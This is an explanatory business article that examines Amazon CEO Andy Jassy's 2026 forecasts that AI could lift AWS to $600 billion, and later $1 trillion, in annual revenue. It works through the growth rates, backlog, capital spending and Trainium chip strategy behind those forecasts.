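# Andy Jassy's forecast that AI could lift AWS to $600 billion in annual revenue

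## What Jassy said and how Amazon measures its cloud business

On 17 March 2026 Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told employees that artificial intelligence (AI) gave Amazon Web Services (AWS) a chance to become at least twice as large as he had long expected. AWS is the company's cloud computing division, which rents out computing, storage and software over the internet. Jassy had expected its annual revenue to reach about $300 billion in about ten years, and twice that is $600 billion. AWS had sales of $128.7 billion in 2025, so it would have to grow to between four and five times that size to reach $600 billion.

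At a regular Amazon all-hands meeting that also covered drone deliveries, advertising and groceries, Jassy told staff he had long pictured AWS growing into a business of about $300 billion a year, "call it 10 years from now". With what was happening in AI, he said, "AWS has a chance to be at least double that." The remarks became public when Reuters, which had reviewed them, published *Amazon CEO sees AI doubling prior AWS sales projections*. An Amazon spokesperson declined to add to them.

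Reuters calculated the $600 billion figure by doubling Jassy's older estimate; the figure does not appear in his quoted words. Reuters also supplied the year in its headline, 2036. Jassy said "ten years from now" about the older estimate, which he had held for some time, and gave no date for the doubled one. The growth rate AWS would need depends on that date. Reuters calculated an average of nearly 17% a year, the constant yearly growth (compound annual growth rate) that takes $128.7 billion to $600 billion in ten years. But ten years of growth on 2025 sales ends in 2035. If AWS has until the end of 2036, the rate it needs drops to 15%.

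Jassy also did not say how much of the $600 billion would come from AI and how much from AWS's other services. He gave no profit figure, so the forecast is consistent with AWS keeping today's margins or earning much thinner ones. He said AWS "has a chance" of reaching $600 billion, but did not say how likely he thought that was.

At the meeting, Jassy also answered staff questions about Amazon's plan to invest roughly $200 billion in 2026, which had sent its shares down sharply. He said the company had "very clear and significant demand signals" and was not merely hoping that AI would be big. He explained that AWS must pay for land, power, buildings and chips a couple of years before it earns anything from them, so the faster it grows, the more it has to spend up front.

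### A remark to staff and guidance to investors

Amazon publishes formal expectations, known as guidance, with each set of quarterly results. On 5 February 2026, Amazon (2026) told investors to expect first-quarter sales of $173.5 billion to $178.5 billion and operating income of $16.5 billion to $21.5 billion. These ranges covered only that quarter and applied to the company as a whole. Amazon warned that its results are "inherently unpredictable" and could be affected by many factors, including exchange rates and the supply of memory chips. Amazon also assumed that it would complete no further acquisitions, restructurings or legal settlements.

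Amazon's guidance in late October took the same form. Herrera (2026) reported in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* that the company expected fourth-quarter sales of $240 billion to $247 billion and operating income of $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion. Analysts had predicted more profit, and the shortfall was one of several worries that evening, when the shares initially fell 5%. Investors can check a range like this within about three months, but they can't hold Jassy to his forecast in the same way because he gave only a chance, of unstated size, that AWS would reach $600 billion in annual revenue around 2036.

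News coverage dropped some of the hedging. Within hours, SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy forecasts cloud revenue to hit $600B by 2036* (2026) called the remark a "bold forecast" and the $600 billion Jassy's "new target". "Forecast" is acceptable shorthand, but "target" goes too far, because managers commit to targets and budget towards them, and nothing in Jassy's reported words amounts to that. By the end of October, he had made a larger claim directly to investors, of more than $1 trillion within five to ten years, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Andy Jassy’s prediction*.

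### What AWS sells and how it charges

*Segment Information*, a note to Amazon's annual accounts, defines AWS as covering worldwide sales of "compute, storage, database, and other services" to start-ups, enterprises, government agencies and academic institutions. Compute is processing power, which lets customers run programs on Amazon's machines instead of buying, housing and maintaining their own. The core AWS service for this is Elastic Compute Cloud, or EC2. Storage holds customers' files, and databases keep their records in a form that programs can search. The alternative, running everything on a company's own servers, is called "on-premises".

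AWS's AI services are built on top of these. The main one is Bedrock, which lets customers run AI models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. These are the two AI labs (companies that build the most capable models) that matter most to AWS. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, as distinct from training, the long computation that produces the model. AWS sells capacity for both, partly on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, which competes with Nvidia's. Jassy said in October that inference brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

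On the same call, Jassy said AI work also increases sales of other AWS services. He described customers who keep their data and applications in AWS, run models close to that data, and then need more ordinary computing, storage and networking for the software agents that use the models. If he is right, it would be hard to separate AI revenue cleanly from the rest, a split his March remark did not include. Counting only Bedrock and AI-chip sales would leave out other revenue that exists only because of AI.

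Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* describe two main ways that AWS charges customers. Most revenue comes from metered use, which Amazon records as the customer uses the service, based on the quantity of computing or storage delivered. AWS also sells some services, including compute and databases, as a fixed quantity over a set term, and Amazon records that revenue evenly across the term. A customer that signs up for $36 million of fixed capacity over three years adds $1 million a month to AWS's sales, regardless of how much of that capacity it uses.

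Metered pricing lets customers pay more when they use more and less when they cut back. Holger Mueller, a Constellation Research analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, argued that companies prefer this flexibility because they cannot predict how much AI computing they will need. He therefore thought growth of 17% a year for a decade was feasible. This is a sound reason for companies to rent capacity, but it doesn't show how much they will want. Customers may also use that flexibility to cut their spending in a bad year.

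AWS accounts for less than half of Amazon's sales but more than half of its profit. Amazon (2026) reported these results for its three segments in the quarter ending 30 September 2026, and the shares and margins are calculated from them.

| Segment | Sales | Share of sales | Operating profit | Share of operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | $112.9bn | 56% | $8.7bn | 31% | 8% |
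| International | $43.1bn | 21% | $1.6bn | 6% | 4% |
| AWS | $46.0bn | 23% | $17.8bn | 63% | 39% |

The first two segments are mostly the online stores, along with their advertising and subscriptions. Their sales were a little low for the season because Amazon had moved Prime Day into the previous quarter in most large countries, which makes AWS's share of sales look slightly bigger than it otherwise would. AWS has long earned a larger share of Amazon's profit than of its sales. SiliconANGLE put AWS at about 70% of Amazon's operating income in 2025, but the share was 57% by Amazon's own figures ($45.6 billion of $80.0 billion).

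### The measures in Amazon's accounts

Operating margin, the last column of the table, is operating profit as a share of revenue. Operating profit is what remains after the costs of running the business and before interest and tax. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) gives more exact figures for AWS, $17.77 billion of operating profit on $45.98 billion of sales, which is a margin of 38.6%. Operating profit leaves out gains on investments, so the $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Amazon's stake in Anthropic raised the company's net income in the third quarter of 2025 but not its operating profit.

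A run rate is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. AWS's quarterly revenue of $45.98 billion gives a run rate of $184 billion, the figure that Amazon and most reporters quote. Because it reflects the current pace, a growing business's run rate is always higher than its sales over the past year. In the last quarter of 2025, AWS sold $35.6 billion, a run rate of $142 billion, while its sales for all of 2025 were $128.7 billion.

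Jassy blurred annual revenue and run rate in March, when he called the $300 billion "annual revenue, run rate." If the $600 billion is a run rate, AWS would reach it with a single quarter of $150 billion in sales. If AWS were growing at just under 17% a year by then, its sales over the year ending with that quarter would be about $567 billion. The gap is modest next to the other uncertainties and amounts to a few months' growth, but it makes the forecast a little easier to meet than "$600 billion in annual sales" suggests.

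Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as land, data centres, power equipment, servers and chips. Amazon's capex was $75.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mainly for AWS and AI infrastructure, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese-language account of the October earnings call. That is well above the $46 billion AWS took in from customers over the same three months.

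Amazon's capex totals for the year cover the whole company. It announced its original $200 billion plan as spending "across Amazon" and raised it to $220 billion in July. Millward attributed the $220 billion to AWS, but D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, noted that it also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites. According to 鲍, AWS gets most of it. Comparing the full $220 billion with AWS's revenue therefore overstates what the cloud business costs to build, by an amount that can't be calculated from those totals.

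Amazon defines free cash flow as cash from operations minus purchases of property and equipment, net of any sale proceeds and incentives. This figure also covers the whole company. In the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion and its net purchases totaled $210.7 billion, so free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier.

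In the same results, Amazon reported a company-wide operating margin of 13.9%, the highest in its history. It can report a record margin despite a large outflow of cash because operating profit and free cash flow count purchases at different times. If Amazon pays $10 billion for servers that it expects to last five years, free cash flow immediately drops by the full $10 billion. Operating profit drops by only $2 billion a year, because accountants spread the cost over the servers' expected life as depreciation. Depreciation lags behind spending when spending climbs as steeply as it has in 2026, so AWS's 38.6% margin does not yet include most of the cost of the newest data centres.

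Amazon has to judge how long its equipment will last. In January 2025 it shortened the expected life of some of its servers and networking gear from six years to five, because AI was making technology improve faster. According to Amazon's annual accounts, the change added $1.4 billion to that year's depreciation and amortisation, mostly at AWS.

Backlog, which accountants call "remaining performance obligations", is the value of services that customers have signed contracts for but AWS has not yet delivered or counted as revenue. It stood at $578 billion in October, at least double the level a year earlier, according to 鲍. That is a little over three years of sales at the current run rate, though customers will not draw on it evenly and some contracts run much longer. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it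 uses the capacity, as Herrera reported from the lab's share prospectus. Spread evenly, that would be about $11 billion a year. Backlog is firmer than a run rate because customers have signed for it, but AWS will collect the money only if they can pay. Backlog also excludes much of the metered business, since a customer with no minimum commitment adds nothing to it, however much that customer spends each month.

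## How the estimate went from $300 billion to $1 trillion

Reuters cited no occasion before the March meeting on which Jassy had given his older figure of $300 billion, and no other public statement of it has surfaced, though he may have made one. The date he settled on it matters because, if AWS was half its 2025 size at the time, reaching $300 billion in ten years would have required the same yearly growth as reaching $600 billion in ten years from 2025's sales. In that case, doubling the estimate in March only matched AWS's growth since then.

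For four months after giving employees the doubled figure, Jassy did not repeat it publicly. In the part of his April letter to shareholders that Amazon published on its website, he wrote that growth from AI was unprecedented and that future growth would be "even bigger", but he gave no figure for AWS's future sales.

He gave investors a number on 30 July, on the call that followed Amazon's second-quarter results. Amazon had once thought of AWS as "a few hundred billion dollar revenue business", he said, according to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call. Now it believed AWS would be at least double that, and would "very possibly be a $1 trillion annual revenue business for us in time", as Fortune (2026) quoted him. (The transcript has "very positively", almost certainly a mishearing.)

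In March, Jassy said AWS had "a chance" of at least doubling the old $300 billion estimate. By July he believed that it would, and he hedged about $1 trillion instead. He was a little less sure of that figure later in the July call, when he told an analyst that AWS "has the potential to be" that large, according to another transcript published by VectorShift. The venture investor Tunguz pointed out that Jassy gave no timeline for reaching it.

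In its third-quarter results on 29 October, Amazon quoted Jassy as saying that no business had ever had a trillion dollars of revenue and that "we may have two of them in the next 5-10 years", meaning AWS and the stores business. He seems to have gone further on the call that evening. D'Innocenzio and 鲍 both reported him as believing that AWS will pass $1 trillion within that period, whereas Bishop wrote that it "could". Because D'Innocenzio was paraphrasing and 鲍 was translating into Chinese, the "may" in the written results is the safest guide to how much Amazon was prepared to claim.

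With $1 trillion in annual revenue, AWS would be larger than all of Amazon is now. Amazon's total sales, including stores and advertising, were about $797 billion over the four quarters to September 2026.

In the October results, Jassy also projected that AWS's revenue would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which outsiders can check much sooner than the $1 trillion estimate. Such a two-year outlook is reportedly rare for the company. Jassy had hinted at his reasons in July, when he said that customers had already reserved most of AWS's 2027 capacity and "quite a bit" of its 2028 capacity. Those reservations support the two-year projection, while the $1 trillion estimate depends mostly on sales that AWS has yet to make.

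### AWS's sales over the same period

Jassy raised his forecast as AWS's growth sped up. The latest available quarterly growth rate was 24% in March, 36.7% in July and 39.3% in October.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Increase on previous quarter | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | about $29bn | about 17% | – | $117bn |
| Q2 2025 | $30.9bn | about 17% | about $2bn | $123bn |
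| Q3 2025 | $33.0bn | 20.2% | $2.1bn | $132bn |
| Q4 2025 | $35.6bn | 24% | $2.6bn | $142bn |
| Q1 2026 | $37.6bn | 28% | $2.0bn | $150bn |
| Q2 2026 | $42.2bn | 36.7% | $4.6bn | $169bn |
| Q3 2026 | $46.0bn | 39.3% | $3.7bn | $184bn |

The figure for the first quarter of 2025 is that year's $128.7 billion minus the other three quarters. Small mismatches in the last two columns come from rounding.

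In mid-2025, investors doubted AWS's place in AI, and Jassy was still defending it. *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy unleashed a meticulous 8-minute defense of AWS’ standing* (Del Rey, 2025) describes his long answer to a sceptical analyst. AWS's growth began to climb the next quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). It reached 20.2%, a pace Jassy said AWS had not seen since 2022 (Futurum Group, *Amazon Q3 FY 2025 Earnings*). By April 2026, Amazon (2026) was reporting AWS's fastest growth in 15 quarters, and in July Amazon (2026) reported its fastest in 18.

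The fourth column shows that AWS's quarterly revenue rose by $4.6 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, by far its largest increase, and then by $3.7 billion in the third. Year-on-year growth, in the third column, still rose that quarter because it includes everything AWS has added over four quarters. The second quarter's large increase will stay in that measure until the middle of 2027.

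Even so, AWS grew fast enough in the latest quarter to meet Jassy's projection if it keeps up that pace. Revenue rose 8.9% in three months, which compounds to about 41% a year. AWS would have to sustain that rate for nine more quarters in a row, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. Because each increase builds on the last, the revenue it adds each quarter would have to double, from about $4 billion now to about $8 billion by the end of 2028.

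### The growth each figure needs

Reuters's figure of nearly 17% a year for $600 billion is the compound growth rate over ten years. Sales would have to reach 4.66 times their 2025 level, which takes growth of 16.6% a year. Reaching $300 billion, or 2.33 times 2025 sales, would take 8.8% a year.

AWS grew 19% in 2025, according to Reuters. Reaching the old estimate of $300 billion would take average growth of less than half that rate over the next decade, while reaching $600 billion would take a rate only a couple of points below it. The new forecast was therefore less daring than a doubling sounds, although AWS would have to sustain that growth for ten years, from a base that would soon be very large.

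The October forecast starts from a higher base. AWS took in $125.8 billion over the first three quarters of 2026. If it takes in $50 billion in the fourth, about 9% more than in the third and 40% more than a year earlier, sales for 2026 would be about $176 billion, up 37% on 2025. Going by last year's timetable, the actual figure should be available early in 2027. An error of $1 billion in the fourth-quarter assumption would change the year's total by about 0.6%, too little to affect what follows.

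That higher base explains much of the move from $600 billion to $1 trillion. At the 16.6% annual growth implied by Jassy's March remark, 2026's sales would grow to about $820 billion in 2036. More than half of the extra $400 billion therefore comes from a single year of unusually fast growth and an end date one year later. The rest comes from a slightly higher growth rate, since reaching $1 trillion in 2036, the far end of his range, would take 19% a year from 2026.

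### If growth stays above 40% until 2028

Growth of exactly 40% would take AWS from $176 billion in 2026 to about $246 billion in 2027 and $345 billion in 2028. Jassy said "over 40%", so these are minimums. AWS would pass $300 billion in 2028, at least seven years sooner than he once expected, and add nearly $100 billion of sales that year.

Investors will be able to check the projection against AWS's quarterly results. If revenue in each quarter of 2027 is 40% higher than in the same quarter of 2026, AWS will report about $53 billion for the first quarter, $59 billion for the second, $64 billion for the third and $70 billion for the fourth. The projection is for whole years, so one low quarter would not disprove it, but several in a row would.

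From $345 billion in 2028, AWS would need to grow by about 7% a year to reach $600 billion by 2036, less than the 8.8% a year that the old $300 billion estimate required from 2025. If AWS grew by 10% a year after 2028, a quarter of its current pace, it would reach about $739 billion in 2036. Accepting the two-year projection therefore largely means accepting the March forecast too, unless growth is expected to fall below about 7% a year afterwards.

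The $1 trillion estimate remains open to dispute, and the growth it requires depends heavily on the date. To reach it by 2036, AWS would need to grow about 14% a year after 2028. To reach it by 2031, AWS would need to grow about 43% a year, which is faster than it is growing now, with annual revenue already at $345 billion or more. Growing 40% a year through 2031 would bring it to about $946 billion.

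Jassy's five-year date looks a little easier to meet if he meant a run rate, as he seemed to in March. If AWS kept growing at its present 40% a year, October's run rate would rise to about $990 billion in five years. Reaching $1 trillion in ten years would require 18% a year, a little under half the present rate, so both ends of his range fit these growth rates fairly closely. Tunguz did a similar calculation in July, when the run rate was $169 billion, and found that AWS would reach $1 trillion in 5.7 years at 37% growth and in 9.8 years at 20%.

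Large businesses seldom grow at one rate for years and then switch to another, so a gradual slowdown is more plausible. If growth were 40% in 2028 and then fell by five percentage points each year, AWS would pass $600 billion in 2030 and reach about $1.04 trillion in 2033, near the middle of Jassy's range. AWS could therefore reach $1 trillion without sustaining 40% growth, but growth would have to slow gently. In this example, it would still be 25% in 2031, when AWS would have sales of about $756 billion.

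### If growth slows sooner

The next table shows what happens if AWS grows more slowly in 2027 and 2028 than Jassy projects. Every row starts from $176 billion in 2026, and the last three columns give the yearly growth AWS would need after 2028.

| Growth in both 2027 and 2028 | Sales in 2028 | For $600bn by 2036 | For $1tn by 2036 | For $1tn by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $345bn | 7% | 14% | 43% |
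| 30% | $297bn | 9% | 16% | 50% |
| 20% | $253bn | 11% | 19% | 58% |
| 10% | $213bn | 14% | 21% | 68% |

The 2031 date for reaching $1 trillion is more sensitive to slower growth than the 2036 date. If AWS grows 30% in both 2027 and 2028 instead of 40%, it would need to grow 50% a year from 2029 to 2031, and there is little reason to expect that of a business that has just missed its projection. Even after two years at 20%, AWS could still reach $1 trillion in 2036 by growing 19% a year, about as fast as it grew in 2025. But it would have to average that rate for eight more years, so any weaker year would have to be offset by a stronger one.

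The $600 billion is much harder to rule out. To reach it, AWS needs to grow 11% a year afterwards in the 20% row and 14% a year in the 10% row. Even 14% is below its growth in early 2025, before the current surge. The March forecast could come true even if the October projection does not, because AWS's sales in 2026 are already well above what the forecast required by this point.

AWS's growth has slowed quickly before. Amazon called AWS's growth in the second quarter of 2026 its fastest in 18 quarters, which means the last comparable rate was at the end of 2021. By late 2025, a rate of 20.2% was the best since 2022. Growth had therefore fallen from more than 36.7% to less than 20.2% in little more than a year, when AWS was less than half its present size.

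If AWS grows by 40% in 2027 and growth then drops similarly, to 20% in 2028 and 10% a year after that, its annual sales would reach about $633 billion in 2036. That would meet the forecast Jassy gave his staff but fall more than a third short of the one he gave investors. If growth slowed earlier, to 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% a year after that, sales in 2036 would be about $520 billion, below both forecasts.

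## The case for a much larger AWS

In Amazon's April letter to shareholders, Jassy explained why he expected so much growth. He addressed the debate over whether AI is over-hyped, whether it is a bubble and whether the returns will be appealing. His answers, "at least for Amazon", were "no, no, and yes".

He argued there and on two later earnings calls that people and companies are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology. Companies, he said, want to run it close to the data and applications they already have, and AWS holds more of those than anyone else. Once their AI is running in AWS, they need more ordinary computing and storage too. In his account, customers commit to much of the new capacity before Amazon pays for it, and they use it almost as soon as Amazon installs it. If all of that is right, AWS's sales depend mainly on how fast it can build, and $600 billion looks like a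 cautious forecast.

### How fast AI is spreading

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, Jassy wrote, four times faster than TikTok and 15 times faster than Instagram. By April it had more than 900 million weekly users. These figures show how quickly people will try a free app, but AWS needs spending from companies, which have much more to change when they put AI into their billing or customer service. Jassy also cited the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, each reportedly approaching $30 billion. These are more relevant because they show that customers were already paying for AI on a large scale.

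Jassy also compared AI with electricity, which took 40 years to spread after Edison opened his first commercial power station in 1882, and wrote that AI appeared to be moving ten times faster. At that rate, AI would take four years to spread, a period that ended in November 2026 if counted from ChatGPT's launch. Yet Millward reported that Jassy told investors in October that enterprises were still very early in using inference at scale. Their slow start leaves plenty of room for growth, but it also makes ChatGPT a poor guide to how fast enterprises will adopt AI.

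### The comparison with AWS's early years

Three years after its commercial launch, AWS had a run rate of $58 million. Three years into the AI wave, Jassy wrote, AWS's AI business had a run rate of more than $15 billion, nearly 260 times as much. Amazon had not reported this kind of AI revenue figure before, according to GeekWire.

The ratio is correct, but the two businesses started from very different positions. The young AWS had to persuade companies to rent computers from an online shop when few of them rented computing from anyone. When ChatGPT appeared, AWS was already selling tens of billions of dollars of services a year. It could offer AI to companies that already had accounts, contracts and data with it, and use existing profits to buy the chips. Even a fairly ordinary new product from such a company should be far bigger after three years than AWS was at the same age. Some of the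 AI revenue may also be money that the same customers would otherwise have spent on other AWS services, whereas the early AWS had no older cloud business to take sales from.

Comparing AI revenue with AWS's total revenue is more informative. GeekWire compared the $15 billion with AWS's total run rate of $142 billion, which makes AI about 11% of the business. That is a substantial new line of sales, but much less dramatic than "260 times" suggests.

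The ratio is also no basis for projecting AI revenue. AWS's annual sales in 2025 were about 2,200 times that early $58 million. If AI revenue grew by the same multiple from $15 billion, it would reach $33 trillion a year, roughly the size of the whole US economy. Jassy made no such projection, and AI revenue will have to grow by a far smaller multiple than AWS's sales did.

The subsequent growth in AWS's AI revenue is better evidence for Jassy's case. By the second quarter of 2026, the AI run rate had passed $25 billion, according to VectorShift's transcript of the July call. That was about two-thirds higher than three months earlier, and about 15% of AWS's sales.

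### Running AI beside existing data

Jassy expects companies to run their AI in AWS largely because their other systems are there. An AI agent that handles a refund may need to look up the order, the payment and the delivery before it replies. Each lookup takes longer if the model runs in one company's data centre and the records are in another's. Jassy said this delay is why customers want the two close together. But the delay is usually short compared with the time a large model takes to answer, so a stronger reason is probably the trouble of copying sensitive records to a second cloud and securing them there.

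AWS's established customers weaken the $58 million comparison, but they also give AWS an advantage over rivals. A rival with an equally good model service would still have to persuade them to move their data or connect two clouds. In its October results, Amazon reported that Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier. That fits Jassy's argument, but companies could also be choosing Bedrock for its range of models, another attraction he often mentions. He told investors that Bedrock could become as large as EC2, the core computing service.

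But companies are willing to spread their systems across several clouds. Scott Morrell, who runs the cloud services firm Centroid Systems, told Millward that about 40% of the firm's new work combines Oracle's cloud with AWS, Microsoft's Azure or others. Centroid has long specialised in Oracle, so its clients are not typical, but their choices suggest that holding a company's data gives AWS a head start on that company's AI work without guaranteeing that AWS will win it.

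### AI's pull on ordinary computing

AI models run mostly on accelerators, chips that carry out many similar calculations at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Amazon's own accelerator is called Trainium. Most other software runs on general-purpose processors (CPUs), which suit varied, step-by-step work. AWS rents out both kinds of chip, and Amazon calls AWS's non-AI services "core".

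An AI agent needs both accelerators and CPUs. If a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its software, the model runs on an accelerator to read the code and propose a change. The agent then uses a CPU to open files, install the program and run its tests. The model reads the test results on the accelerator and tries again if necessary. An agent can repeat this cycle many times an hour without a person at the keyboard, so it can use far more CPU time than an employee doing the same job.

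Reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, also needs CPUs. To teach a model to write software, a lab may run millions of its attempts in separate small computing environments and test each result. On the July call, Jassy said this work and agents' use of tools were "mostly done on CPUs". That fairly describes the environments and the tests, but the model still needs accelerators to produce each attempt and learn from it.

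AI also increases demand for storage. Companies have to keep the data their models use, often in vector databases, which represent text as lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings.

Between the first and second quarters of 2026, AWS's total run rate rose by about $18 billion, and its AI run rate rose by about $10 billion. The core business outside AI therefore added about $8 billion, or $2 billion in quarterly sales, nearly as much as all of AWS was adding each quarter in 2025. The $8 billion estimate could be off by a few billion dollars because Amazon gave the AI run rate for each quarter only as a minimum.

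AWS's recent growth does not come from AI services alone. Jassy said AI revenue was growing by triple-digit percentages, so it had at least doubled in a year. If the run rate was $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026, it was at most $12.5 billion a year earlier, and the core business grew by between about 16% and 30% over that year.

It is harder to establish how much of that core growth AI caused. Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's finance chief, told investors that when customers invest in AI, "we see a corresponding increase in core consumption". But Jassy gave a second cause on the same call, saying that about 85% of the world's IT spending is still on-premises and that more large companies are planning to move to the cloud. Olsavsky connected the two, saying that companies are moving sooner to get the full benefit of AI. Neither put a number on the effect. A company that is doing well may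 also buy more of everything, so its AI and core spending can rise together without one causing the other.

### Demand signed in advance

In the letter, Jassy wrote that Amazon was not spending about $200 billion in 2026 "on a hunch". He cited OpenAI's commitment of more than $100 billion and said customers had already committed to "a substantial portion" of the AWS capacity the spending would pay for. In July he said most AI capacity was going to customers on contracts of at least five years.

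Amazon can also hold back part of the spending if demand weakens. It usually buys servers and networking equipment only a few months before using them, and Jassy said it would not buy them without demand. It has less flexibility with data centres, which it starts paying for about two years before they can hold servers.

AWS's backlog of signed contracts has kept growing, from $496 billion in July to $578 billion in October. AWS removes work from the backlog as it delivers it, so customers must have signed at least $82 billion of new commitments in one quarter, well above AWS's sales of $46 billion.

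Even so, the backlog alone isn't enough to meet Jassy's projections. If AWS grows by 40% in both 2027 and 2028, its sales over those two years will total about $591 billion, slightly more than the entire October backlog. Some of that backlog runs into the 2030s, so AWS will need many more contracts and a lot of metered use to meet even the two-year projection.

### Capacity that sells as Amazon installs it

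Jassy wrote in April that AWS was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it but still couldn't meet all demand. Two large customers had asked to buy all of its 2026 capacity on Graviton, Amazon's own CPU, and AWS had turned them down to protect other customers. Gerut reported that AWS would still be short of capacity after Jassy raised the year's spending to $220 billion in July.

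In October Jassy told investors that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up", as D'Innocenzio reported. That rate is about 2.25 million chips a year, only slightly more than the 2.1 million or more that Amazon had received in the 12 months before its April results. Each newer chip does more work, so AWS's computing capacity is growing faster than its number of chips.

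This is good evidence that demand exceeds supply at today's prices and that AWS could have sold more in 2026. It is weaker evidence of how much more, because customers who expect a shortage have reason to ask for more than they need. The two requests for an entire year's supply may partly reflect that.

### Amazon's chips as a source of revenue

Amazon's three main chip products are Graviton, Trainium and Nitro. Graviton, which dates from 2018, competes with processors from Intel and others that use the older x86 design. Nitro handles networking inside AWS's servers. Together, the three products had a run rate of more than $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $25 billion in the second.

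Amazon does not yet sell these chips. It rents out servers that contain them, through EC2, so the chip revenue is already part of AWS's sales. Rent from a Trainium server presumably also counts as AI revenue, so adding the two $25 billion figures would count some sales twice. Jassy did not explain in the letter how Amazon divides a server's rent between the chip and everything around it.

He estimated that the run rate would be about $50 billion if the chips business were a separate company selling its 2026 output to AWS and others. Much of the difference is probably due to timing, because a seller records the full price of a chip at once, while AWS collects rent on it for years. The $50 billion indicates how many chips Amazon is making, but it is not extra income, because Amazon would be buying most of them from itself and sales between two parts of one company cancel out in its accounts.

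AWS would probably have earned much of the current $25 billion without Amazon's own chips, because it could have rented out servers with Intel or Nvidia chips instead. Amazon's chips add most to revenue where AWS could not have bought enough from other suppliers. More than half of the AI chips AWS received in the year to April were Trainium, so without them it would have had far less AI capacity to rent out.

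The largest orders come from the two AI labs. OpenAI has committed to about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and Anthropic will secure up to five gigawatts. Data centre companies describe capacity by the electricity it needs, and AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power in all of 2025. Jassy also named Uber, Pinterest and several start-ups as Trainium users. Revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton rose more than twentyfold in a year, according to 鲍.

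### Amazon's chips as a way to cut costs

Jassy's main claim for the chips concerns price-performance, the amount of computing a customer gets for each dollar.

| Chip | Jassy's claim | Cost of the same work | Demand in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | up to 40% better than x86 processors | up to 29% lower | 98% of the 1,000 largest EC2 customers used it |
| Trainium2 | about 30% better than comparable GPUs | about 23% lower | largely sold out |
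| Trainium3 | 30–40% better than Trainium2 | 23–29% lower | nearly all taken |
| Trainium4 | none given | – | a significant part reserved, about 18 months before general release |

The third column is calculated from the second. If a dollar buys 30% more computing, the same work costs 1/1.3, or 77%, of the original price. The figures are Amazon's own claims, and Jassy did not name the rival chips or the tasks behind them. Multiplying the gains for Trainium2 and Trainium3 would not give a lead over Nvidia, because Nvidia has released better chips in the meantime. Customers have taken nearly all the supply, which somewhat supports the claims, although in a shortage they might accept a chip that was only as good as its rivals.

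AWS expects to save money too. Jassy wrote that, at scale, Trainium would save tens of billions of dollars in capital spending a year and add "several hundred basis points" to the operating margin compared with running inference on other companies' chips. A gain of 300 basis points, or three percentage points, would give AWS an extra $3 billion of operating profit on every $100 billion of inference sales. Bedrock already runs most of its inference on Trainium.

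Lower costs do not automatically bring higher revenue. Customers using Graviton and Trainium reportedly saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter, equal to about 4% of AWS's sales. If those customers would have bought the same amount of computing anyway, AWS gave up that revenue. Cheaper chips help AWS towards $600 billion only if lower prices lead customers to run much more or help AWS win work from competitors. The number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, grew nearly 17-fold on Bedrock in a year, but better models may have contributed as much to that growth as lower prices.

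### Selling Trainium outside AWS

During 2026, Amazon moved towards selling Trainium directly. In April, Jassy wrote that it was "quite possible" Amazon would one day sell racks of its chips to other companies. By June it was in talks to do so, according to *Amazon in Talks to Sell Custom AI Chips* (Curry, 2026). In July Jassy said there was "a real chance" of this, and in October he said Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside AWS in late 2027. Trainium4 should become widely available at about the same time.

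Amazon has also made it easier to switch to Trainium. Developers write most AI software with PyTorch, a free set of programming tools, and moving that software to a new kind of chip used to take months of rewriting and testing. According to *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* (Schultz, 2026), an article on Amazon's own website, new Amazon software called TorchNeuron lets existing PyTorch code run on Trainium after a single change to the code's settings. This matters most for smaller customers, which can't spare engineers for months to adapt their code.

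Direct sales would bring in money from companies that want Trainium in their own data centres. Jassy described the plan as a multibillion-dollar business, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). But $10 billion a year would be only 1% of $1 trillion, so sales would have to be far larger than "multibillion" suggests to affect the long-range forecast. Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* that Amazon left important terms unstated.

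Selling chips could also take business away from AWS. A customer that buys Trainium for its own building no longer has to rent it, and may need less of the storage and ordinary computing that Jassy expects AI to bring in. While chips are scarce, every rack Amazon sells also leaves AWS one fewer to rent out. In July the Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked Jassy how the returns from selling Trainium would compare with those from AWS's main business. Jassy talked about demand for the chips but did not compare the returns.

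### Analysts who share the view

Several outside analysts find Amazon's case convincing. Futurum Group's *Amazon Q2 2026* accepts most of Amazon's argument. It argues that AWS benefits when companies run AI near the data, applications and security controls they already have on AWS. It also argues that signed contracts justify continued building and that Amazon's chips are strategically important. It sees the largest long-term opportunity in companies' everyday systems, most of which do not yet use much AI.

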